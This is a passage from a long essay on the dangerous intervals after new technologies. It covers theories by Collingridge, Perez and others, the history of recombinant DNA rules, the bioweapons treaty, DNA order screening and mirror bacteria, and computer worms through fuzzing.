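Several of the essay's forecasts were wrong. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), an annotated copy, points out that energy did not become almost free, that nobody can control the weather, and that nuclear weapons spread less than people in the 1950s expected. The last point bears most directly on von Neumann's argument against bans, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited the development of a particular technology for more than fifty years without a world government. The treaty could do this because bomb material is hard to make. Von Neumann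 was thinking mainly about knowledge, which is hard to contain, so his argument is stronger for technologies that need little else.

Von Neumann's advice is also thin. *From a 1955 article written by von Neumann*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's remark that it sounds like the smartest man in the world admitting he is "not sure what to do". Von Neumann might have accepted that, since he thought most first guesses about the effects of a new technology are wrong. A larger problem is that people have to keep making correct decisions, because even a small yearly chance of a fatal mistake adds up over decades.

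### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify it. By the time the harm is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge wanted decisions about technology to be acceptable even if they turned out to be wrong.

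Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, and governments could have changed the rules for its use, but nobody could foresee the smog or the way cars would reshape towns. Today the harm is plain, but roads, suburbs, oil refineries and millions of jobs depend on the car. He called this process entrenchment. Other technologies adjust to the new one, so changing it means changing them too.

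Leaded gasoline, which Collingridge also studied, shows entrenchment well but is a weaker example of the other half of the dilemma, the difficulty of foreseeing harm early. It went on sale in the United States in 1923. Carmakers then designed engines that needed it, and the country started to phase it out only in the 1970s. But public health experts had warned of lead poisoning at a federal conference in 1925. Early control failed partly because the industry had more influence than its critics. Early ignorance is also sometimes a result of who does the research. In a passage on how experts come to dominate a field, Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recall that the leading authority on lead in the 1930s set a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

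Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to escape the dilemma by predicting better, as many people have done. He recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct at little cost. He preferred many small units to a few huge ones, low fixed costs to high ones, and several competing technologies to dependence on one.

Electricity planning shows what Collingridge wanted to avoid. Large power stations take years to build, so planners have to forecast demand far ahead. They fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast generously and build too much. Customers then use the plentiful electricity, and the planners seem to have been right. Genus and Stirling write that Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". Smaller plants would cost more per unit of electricity, but a mistaken forecast would do less damage.

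Whether flexibility is worth its price is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a flexible design costs an extra c, a mistake would cost L with the rigid design and l with the flexible one, and the chance of a mistake is p. The flexible design is the better buy when

p > c / (L − l)

In an invented example, a flexible design costs 20 more than a rigid one, but a mistake would cost only 10 with the flexible design, compared with 100 with the rigid one. The flexible design is cheaper on average if the chance of a mistake is above about 22%.

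Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, raises the strongest objection, that nobody knows these quantities at the start. In 1908 people could not have estimated the cost of air pollution or of monitoring it, so they could not have known how much to spend on keeping the car easy to change. Collingridge's remedy needs some of the foresight he thought impossible. Croy answers that knowledge comes by degrees. The effects of electric cars, for example, were much easier to predict in 1990 than those of gasoline cars had been in 1908. Croy would therefore have developers pursue some easily corrected options, without requiring every technology to be easy to correct.

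*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) points out that the remedy, applied strictly, might also block new technology altogether. It does not work for every kind of harm, either. A city can close a power station that turns out to be a mistake, but nobody can reverse a nuclear war or erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb. When the first serious mistake could be catastrophic, people may have no chance to learn from it and have to act on incomplete knowledge, as biologists did at the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

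### Perez's five surges

Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan-British economist, is more optimistic about the long run. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) she argues that new technologies arrive in clusters, each of which transforms the economy over about half a century.

During the installation period, older industries are running out of profitable projects, so investors put their money into the new technologies. They fund canals, railroads or data networks, often building far more than customers yet need. Some people become very rich while workers in the older industries lose their jobs, and existing laws and institutions do not suit the new economy. Speculation then becomes excessive and ends in a crash.

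The crash leads to a turning point, in which governments regulate finance and create conditions for steadier growth. In the deployment period that follows, companies earn their profits from customers instead of from rising share prices, and the benefits spread more widely. Eventually markets fill up, profits fall, and investors start looking for the next cluster. Technology Magazine's *What is Carlota Perez's Deployment Framework?* (2026) puts the length of the whole sequence at 50 to 60 years. Perez dated the five surges this way:

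| Start | Opening event | Turning point | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford, England | 1793–1797 | 1798–1829 |
| 1829 | Trial of the *Rocket* locomotive in England | 1848–1850 | 1850–1873 |
| 1875 | Andrew Carnegie's steel plant near Pittsburgh | 1893–1895 | 1895–1918 |
| 1908 | Ford's Model T | 1929–1933 in Europe, 1929–1943 in the United States | 1943–1974 |
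| 1971 | Intel's microprocessor | From 2001 | Not yet dated |

The surge that began in 1908 fits best. Cars, oil and mass production fed the boom of the 1920s, which ended in the crash of 1929. The US government then insured bank deposits, regulated the stock market and protected trade unions. After the Second World War, Americans and Western Europeans enjoyed nearly thirty years of fast and widely shared growth. But the crisis that followed the crash had also helped bring Hitler to power in Germany, and the war came before the growth. A turning point can therefore be the most dangerous part of the sequence, even if the technologies behind it are peaceful.

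The dates are the weakest part of the theory. The gaps between opening events range from 33 to 63 years, and Perez had many financial crises to choose from. She treats the milder British panic of 1793 as a turning point but places the severe panics of 1825 and 1873 near the end of a surge. Doubts about the clusters themselves are older. P2P Foundation's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* quotes Perez's remark that followers of the economist Joseph Schumpeter had never been comfortable with his unexplained assumption that innovators appear in groups.

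The surge that began in 1971 was the first real test of Perez's theory, because she could not know how it would end. Her 2002 book treated the crash of internet shares around 2000 as the start of the turning point. But Stratechery, a technology newsletter, quotes a 2019 message in which she compared the present to the 1930s and wrote that there had been two speculative frenzies and still no golden age. She now includes the recession that began in 2007 in the same turning point. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Carlota Perez* quotes her as saying that the collapse has to be bad enough to convince everyone that growth driven by the stock market is over. If so, any crash not followed by a golden age can count as not bad enough, which makes the theory very hard to disprove.

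### Wages in the industrial revolution

Britain's early industrial history can be used to check these theories without having to choose the right crash. In a 2009 article, *Engels' Pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen compared what British workers produced with what they earned.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

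If wages had kept up with output, they would have been about 30% higher in 1840 than they were. Instead, a growing share of national income went to the profits of factory owners and other investors. Wages then grew faster than output, and by 1900 they had closed most of the gap. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as the pause was ending.

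Allen attributes the pause mainly to a shortage of capital. The new machines made investment very profitable, but there was not enough capital to equip most workers with them. Owners reinvested part of their profits, and after several decades there was enough machinery per worker to raise wages generally. In this account, the pause largely ended by itself. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *Power and Progress* (2023), give more credit to trade unions, wider voting rights and inventions that created new kinds of work. Both explanations could be right, since the improvement took decades and involved all of these factors.

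The size of the pause is uncertain. Allen used Charles Feinstein's wage index, but wages improve faster in Gregory Clark's. England's population also roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, which might have pushed wages down if industry had not grown, so slow wage growth does not prove that machines left workers worse off than they would otherwise have been. Still, a worker who started at age ten in 1780 could have worked an entire career before the gains arrived.

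According to Perez's theory, the benefits should have been spreading during the deployment period of her first surge, from 1798 to 1829, but that period falls entirely within the pause. War with France explains part of the hardship, but not the hardship after 1815. The pause fits Ogburn's idea of a long maladjustment better, although Allen attributes it to a shortage of machines rather than of laws.

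### Whether the danger ends by itself

None of the four theories promises that danger will simply go away, although Ogburn and Perez come closest.

| | Source of the danger | How it ends | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogburn | Rules made for older conditions | Pressure for reform builds up, sometimes over decades | New inventions create new lags |
| Von Neumann | Technology too powerful for the size of the Earth and its states | It does not end | People have to keep making good decisions |
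| Collingridge | Harm becomes clear only when change is expensive | Only by deliberate effort, which gets harder with time | Entrenched harm can last indefinitely |
| Perez | Speculation, inequality and outdated institutions | A crash, followed by reform | Another surge begins |

Ogburn and Perez therefore expect repeated dangerous intervals. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* notes that in his theory new lags appear as old ones disappear. So a society can always be in a dangerous interval for one technology or another, even if each interval ends. Ogburn also worried that if inventions came ever faster, lags would pile up until people changed many institutions at once in something like a revolution.

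Von Neumann's danger resembles a state risk, because it lasts as long as powerful technology and rival nations exist together. For Collingridge, the years just after an invention matter for a different reason, because that is when people have the best chance to prevent later harm. This applies even if the technology does little damage at first.

Critics often accuse such theories of technological determinism. LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory* distinguishes a hard version, in which technology governs how a society is organized, from a soft version, in which technology drives change but people can still affect the outcome. Comparisons between countries contradict the hard version. Germany and the United States had similar factories, but Germany introduced workers' compensation about a quarter of a century earlier. The physics of steam was the same in the United States and Britain, but in 1905 boiler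 explosions killed far more people in the United States.

Ogburn's and Perez's theories work well enough with a soft version of technological determinism, in which technology creates the pressure and politics affects how long the bad period lasts and who suffers in it. Collingridge is hardly a determinist, since his remedy depends on people choosing a different design. Von Neumann came closest to the hard version when he wrote that people would exploit climate control once it was possible, but the record of nuclear weapons since 1945 counts against that view.

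The charge of fitting dates after the fact is more serious, and it applies mainly to Ogburn and Perez. Ogburn at least showed his calculation, so readers can check how the lag changes under different assumptions. Perez's opening events are harder to defend, and the historian David Edgerton objects more generally to dating technologies by their invention instead of their use. By contrast, von Neumann predicted that the crisis would probably grow far beyond earlier patterns by 1980. Nuclear arsenals grew enormously by then, though the war he feared did not come. Perez's theory can soon be tested too. If a surge lasts 50 to 60 years, the one that began in 1971 should be over by about 2031, which leaves very little time for its golden age.

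## Genetic engineering and biological weapons, 1972 to 2026

Two early attempts to limit the dangers of biology began at almost the same time. A treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature in April 1972. That year the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford University joined DNA from two viruses, and by 1974 leading researchers were asking one another to postpone some of the experiments this made possible. Scientists observed the voluntary pause, but the Soviet Union violated the binding treaty on an enormous scale.

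### The pause of 1974

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. One of Berg's viruses could cause tumors in animals, and *E. coli*, the bacterium laboratories use most, also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, worried that tumor genes might get into the bacteria and then into laboratory workers. Berg could not rule this out, so he held off on further experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* adds that many newcomers to the field were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and lacked microbiologists' safety habits.

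By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. A year later, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, and admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

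Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine everyone observed the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and some of the scientists best able to do them had signed the letter, giving up their own lead. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most of the American work and could withdraw that funding.

It also helped that the request was short, specific and temporary. A researcher could easily tell which experiments it covered. Vague rules are harder to follow. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the wording of the US government's 2026 policy on research with dangerous pathogens would confuse people.

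Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the pause to a 1939 appeal by a few physicists, who asked colleagues not to publish atomic research that might help Germany. No major laboratory refused the 1974 pause, but the 1939 appeal failed at first because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway and the others then saw little point in holding back.

### Asilomar and the American guidelines

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that most recombinant DNA work should resume with precautions. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk, starting with strict standards and revising them as people learned more. This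 was a practical answer to the Collingridge dilemma because nobody had to know the hazards in advance.

The participants had the most confidence in bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They still wanted to defer some experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and with toxin genes.

The NIH guidelines of July 1976 combined physical containment with these biological barriers. The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. The biological levels ran from EK1, a standard laboratory strain unlikely to settle in the human bowel, to EK3, a weakened strain that researchers had confirmed to be safe by feeding it to animals. At the middle level, EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. About ten would survive a spill of a billion,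 so the physical precautions still mattered.

NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1978. Its researchers had put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into *E. coli*, and mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA work needed only ordinary precautions, and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

Congress passed none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s, according to the National Library of Medicine's history. But in 1977 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance that made the federal guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city. Elsewhere, the guidelines generally bound only institutions that took federal money, and private companies mostly followed them voluntarily.

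The Asilomar statement deals with accidents and how to contain them. Its larger omission is deliberate misuse of the same techniques by a government or a terrorist. The organizers kept the agenda narrow so that the meeting could reach agreement in four days, and there was already a treaty on biological weapons.

### A treaty without inspectors

Japan attacked Chinese cities with plague in the early 1940s, and the United States and the Soviet Union later built large biological weapons programs. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 and prohibits developing, producing or keeping biological weapons. Members may still keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines.

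A laboratory's compliance therefore depends largely on the purpose of its work, which is much harder to check than a quantity of plutonium. The convention did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government expanded its program just as it joined the treaty. Much of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization set up in the early 1970s. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe an effort that employed tens of thousands of people. One aim was to make known pathogens resistant to antibiotics, the kind of work that Berg's group had asked colleagues to put off because it might be dangerous. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

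In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a military laboratory in the city, but had no right to inspect it. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map of where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and sheep and cattle had died farther along the same line.

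The treaty differed from the 1974 pause mostly in how visible cheating would be. Molecular biologists published their results, visited one another's laboratories and depended on the same funders, so cheating would have been easy to notice and could have ended a career. Soviet weapons scientists worked in secret for a government that rewarded them. The treaty did help make biological weapons disreputable, since no state now admits to having any. But members spent six years negotiating an inspection system, and the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defense secrets without catching cheaters. The treaty still has no inspectorate, and the US government says Russia still has an offensive program, which Russia denies.

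### The anthrax letters

Two months after that rejection, someone began mailing anthrax spores to American news organizations and then to two senators. Twenty-two people became ill, and five of them died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's main biodefense laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges. In 2011, a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

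Congress had regulated transfers of the most dangerous pathogens since 1996. After the letters, it barred several groups of people, including those with serious criminal convictions, from possessing these pathogens. A 2002 law made laboratories register their stocks and submit the names of everyone with access for an FBI check. The government also greatly increased spending on biodefense, which led many more people to work with these organisms. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was someone who did this work, and such checks might well have cleared him.

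### Screening DNA orders

The pathogen laws mainly control who can hold samples. In 2002 researchers in New York reported that they had made poliovirus from DNA ordered from a company, without a sample of the virus. As synthetic DNA got cheaper, guarding samples became less useful, and attention shifted to the companies that make the DNA. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

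American policy on screening DNA orders changed several times. In 2009 HHS drafted voluntary advice, the *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, which the government finalized in 2010. A 2024 framework required recipients of federal research funding to buy from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework, which left the future of screening uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

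The replacement came on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that people who receive federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized, except for limited offline use. Researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years for a violation. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

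It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The NIH guidelines had the same gap in 1976, but it matters more here because a person planning an attack is unlikely to have federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover every supplier, and major American DNA companies support legislation for the whole market. They have a commercial reason to, since firms that screen now compete with firms that save money by not screening.

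The Chinese report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) gives three experts' views of the new US policy on synthetic DNA. The bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only to new machines, although many older ones are already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without synthesizing it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder but that determined buyers could still get around the length limit.

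Foreign suppliers are a further problem. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects that these firms may adopt American rules to sell to American customers, which would be quicker than negotiating a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

Screening by only some suppliers does not help much if an attacker can find the ones that don't screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for policies that keep would-be attackers unsure which firms might let an order through. This uncertainty would work better against someone who fears arrest than against someone willing to keep trying.

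### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each building block. A mirror-image bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect such a bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might not recognize it either.

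On December 12, 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria and supported the call with a 299-page technical report. The group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Some of them had worked toward mirror life before deciding against it, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports, and they do not believe anyone is still trying to make mirror bacteria.

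Nobody can make a mirror bacterium today. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it could become possible in ten to thirty years. The danger is also uncertain, because mirror bacteria might find little food in nature. The scientists who issued the warning reply that some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form and that, without predators, the bacteria might spread even where food is scarce. No safe experiment can settle this completely, since the surest test would be to build the organism.

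The warning has had some effect. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells and that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, will not fund such work. In February 2026 the World Health Organization published an explanation of the danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments first, followed by regulation of the enabling technologies. None of these responses is a binding international ban.

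The dispute is now about where research toward mirror bacteria should stop. Mirror-image proteins could make long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make such drugs easier to produce but would also be a step toward mirror bacteria. The biochemist Ting Zhu defended research on mirror molecules in *Nature* in 2025, in one of two articles that *Mirror Life* (2025) discusses. A ban on mirror bacteria would disrupt almost nothing now, because no product, company or career depends on them. A ban on mirror-image ribosomes would disrupt more, but if it comes only after one exists, many more laboratories may be able to complete the remaining steps.

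The 1974 pause is an encouraging precedent for a ban on mirror bacteria because, as in 1974, few laboratories can do the work. But a ban has to last indefinitely, rather than the seven months or so that the pause had to last, while the techniques get easier and the original signers retire.

### Why the record is fairly quiet

| | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| First working use | 1972, joined in a test tube; 1973, in living bacteria | 1940, Japanese plague attacks in China |
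| First serious harm | None established | 1940 |
| Spread beyond the first holder | By 1974 | By the 1940s, when several states had programs |
| First binding rule | 1976 for NIH-funded work; 1977 in Cambridge, Massachusetts | 1925 on use in war; 1975 on possession |
| Lasting fall in harm | No harm to measure | After 1945 for use in war; no clear date for accidents or terrorism |

Biological research as a whole has a worse record than recombinant DNA research. In 1977 an influenza strain from the 1950s reappeared almost unchanged, probably because of a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, and by one estimate it killed about 700,000 people. The origin of Covid-19, which has killed millions, is still disputed. A World Health Organization expert group said in 2025 that the available evidence favored natural spread from animals, but that the group could not rule out a laboratory leak.

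The danger of ordinary recombinant DNA experiments was probably overrated. NIH relaxed its guidelines while the number of experiments was growing enormously. If strict containment had been preventing disasters, some should have followed, but none did. If, for example, laboratories have run a million similar experiments without causing an outbreak, the chance of an outbreak per experiment is very likely below about 3 in a million. But this covers only the kinds of experiment people did, and the most dangerous ones stayed under tight control or never took place. The pause was a reasonable precaution because it did little harm, even though most of the fears turned out to be wrong.

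Deliberate attacks have been rare mainly because they are hard to carry out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 harmed nobody. *Innovation, Dual use, and Security* (Sprinkle, 2013) reviews a collection of case studies that mostly reach the same conclusion. Terrorists without help from a state or company would find the newest techniques far beyond their abilities, partly because much laboratory skill comes from practice and is hard to write down. The anthrax letters are consistent with this if the sender was one of the Army's experts.

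That protection may not last. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that technical barriers are falling faster than regulators can respond, and AI models may replace some of the missing skill. The dangerous interval for biological terrorism could therefore come decades after 1972.

Luck clearly limited the harm at Sverdlovsk. The wind carried the spores away from most of the city's million or so people, and anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. The same failure with a contagious agent could have been far worse.

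Screening DNA orders has probably prevented few attacks. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, Esvelt's group at MIT placed test orders that suppliers should have caught, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. Since nobody is known to have used such gaps in an attack, a shortage of capable attackers explains the rarity of attacks better than good controls do.

The new American policy could produce better evidence because approved screening systems will report flagged orders to the authorities. If investigators find many real plots among those orders, controls are preventing more attacks than they appear to. If investigators find almost none, even after government testers confirm that the systems catch dangerous requests, the danger from mail-order DNA has probably been overrated. Plots that got past screening and failed only because of a technical mistake would suggest that luck prevented the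 attacks. People outside government could distinguish between these explanations only if governments published at least the totals.

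## Computer attacks and software repair, 1988 to 2025

A program for attacking computers requires only an ordinary computer, whereas a nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium, and synthetic DNA comes from companies that a government can regulate. Anyone who obtains an attack program can also copy it for free. Governments have had little success in limiting who has such programs, so defense depends mostly on repairing the software flaws that let intruders in.

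### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the Internet, which at the time connected about 60,000 computers, mainly for researchers. By morning it had reached thousands of them. It made so many copies of itself that the computers slowed down or stopped, though it destroyed no files.

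GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, traced the usual count of 6,000 infected computers to an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of MIT's machines. Someone then applied that fraction to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked around estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers and cost between $100,000 and $10 million. The $100,000 figure must be too low, since two government laboratories alone put their losses at $172,500.

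Users did not know whom to tell about the worm. Many sites disconnected from the Internet, which also cut them off from advice on how to remove the worm. Programmers at Berkeley posted repairs within two days, but more than a month later several companies still had no repairs for their customers. In mid-November the Pentagon's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. It had a core of five people and over 100 specialists on call, but no authority to make anyone follow its advice.

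GAO also explained that publishing a repair reveals the flaw, which starts a race, still familiar to defenders, between intruders and the people who have to install the repair. In October 1988, Berkeley had sent out a repair for a different flaw. Over the next two months, intruders used that flaw to enter computers at the Mitre Corporation and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Mitre had repaired many of its machines but not the one the intruders entered, and one of Livermore's suppliers had not yet provided a repair.

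In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under a computer crime law that Congress had passed in 1986, and the judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. The law punished intruders but required nothing of the companies whose software they exploited. It also did not stop other attacks, such as an unrelated worm that got into NASA's network in October 1989.

### Encryption export limits

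In the 1990s the American government did try to control one kind of software. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a very large number, can read it. It protects bank payments and private messages, but also the communications of foreign armies and criminals, so the government classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough for computers to try them all.

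In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program for strong encryption called PGP, and people abroad soon had copies. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, cracked a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Two years later, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most of its limits on encryption exports in January 2000.

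The export limits probably helped American intelligence agencies for a while, because much of the software that foreigners bought had weak encryption. But they also made ordinary users less safe. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys, which exposed their visitors to eavesdropping. Von Neumann's doubts about containing knowledge apply better to encryption than to the bomb.

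### The worms of 2001 to 2004

By 2001 about half a billion people used the Internet, and most of their computers ran Microsoft Windows, so a single flaw could expose a large share of those computers. Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's products that year. Slammer, Blaster and SoBig followed in 2003, then MyDoom and Sasser in 2004. Slammer disabled cash machines and disrupted an emergency call center near Seattle, six months after Microsoft published a repair for the flaw it exploited.

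In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told employees to put security ahead of new features when the two conflicted. The Register, which printed the memo in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), suspected a public relations exercise. The worst years for worms were still to come, but the company did change how it worked. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) recounts that the Code Red and Nimda worms had made some customers reconsider using its web server software. One team had already stopped development in late 2001 to train its programmers and look for flaws, and thousands of Windows programmers did the same in early 2002.

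From 2003 Microsoft issued most repairs on a fixed day each month so customers could plan for them. In 2004 a free update to Windows XP turned on a firewall by default, which blocked unwanted connections. The company's engineers also improved its compilers, the tools that turn code into working programs, to add some protections automatically. Programmers could then prevent whole classes of attack without being security experts.

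Estimates of the damage differ enormously. Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, compared the figures of two consulting firms:

| Worm or virus | Mi2g, $ billion | Computer Economics, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Love Bug, 2000 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Code Red, 2001 | 2.62 | 2.75 |
| Klez, 2002 | 14.89 | 0.75 |
| Slammer, 2003 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| SoBig, 2003 | 30.91 | 1.10 |

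Both firms sold security services, and outsiders could not check their models. Victims often kept quiet because they feared lawsuits, lost customers or further attacks. Better data are still scarce. NIST, the US standards agency, found that the most statistically reliable source on American losses was a survey covering 2005, to which 8,079 of 36,000 businesses replied.

### Stuxnet and the 2017 attacks

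Earlier worms had mostly wasted people's time and money, but Stuxnet, which a Belarusian security company discovered in June 2010, also broke machinery. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes it as an American and Israeli attack, though neither government has officially admitted to it. Stuxnet used four zero days, which are flaws still unknown to the software's makers and users. Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, but its output of enriched uranium soon recovered.

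Other states soon followed. In August 2012 attackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. In December 2015 hackers widely believed to be Russian cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours.

The attacks of 2017 used a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built to exploit a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April. Microsoft had issued a repair on March 14, but as eWeek points out, not every organization had installed it. On May 12 a worm called WannaCry began locking the files on more than 200,000 computers and demanding payment. English hospitals canceled thousands of appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, limited the worm's spread the same day when he unwittingly triggered an off switch in the program.

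NotPetya followed on June 27. It looked like another demand for ransom but destroyed data permanently. It began in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, puts the cost of WannaCry at $4 billion and accepts a White House estimate of $10 billion for NotPetya, although other estimates for NotPetya range from $3 billion to $57 billion.

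The volume by Harris and colleagues warned in 2016 that tracing such attacks might be practically impossible. Tracing them proved possible but slow. According to Fortune (2017), the White House blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December, seven months after the attack. Reuters' *White House blames Russia for NotPetya cyberattack* (2018) reported that the White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya the following February. By these accounts, two American adversaries had used the NSA's tool within three months of its publication, whereas the Soviet Union had needed four years to match the American atomic bomb.

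### Fuzzing

In 1988 Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working over a telephone line during a thunderstorm when he noticed that noise on the line was crashing ordinary programs. He had his students feed random characters to programs, a technique programmers call fuzzing. The students crashed between a quarter and a third of the standard utilities on every version of the Unix operating system they tested. A crash may be only a nuisance, but it can also indicate a flaw that an intruder could use.

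Fuzzing seemed to favor attackers. It takes little skill, runs unattended and works even on a program whose source code is secret. A software maker has to find and repair every flaw, because an intruder may need only one. In the 1990s, few makers were looking for flaws.

However, makers also had advantages. They can fuzz a program before selling it, when repairs are cheap and no attacker has seen it. They also have the source code, which helps them aim tests at code that earlier tests missed. Microsoft made fuzzing a standard part of its development process in the 2000s. In 2016 Google started OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously tests widely used open-source software. By May 2025 it had helped programmers find and fix more than 13,000 security flaws in about 1,000 projects. Attackers still use fuzzing, but in well-tested programs they now have to look for flaws the makers missed.

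### When more searching helps defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe offer a model of how better searching can help attackers first and defenders later. Suppose a system has N flaws, and measure the attackers' effort A and the defenders' effort D by how many flaws each side would expect to find. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss is

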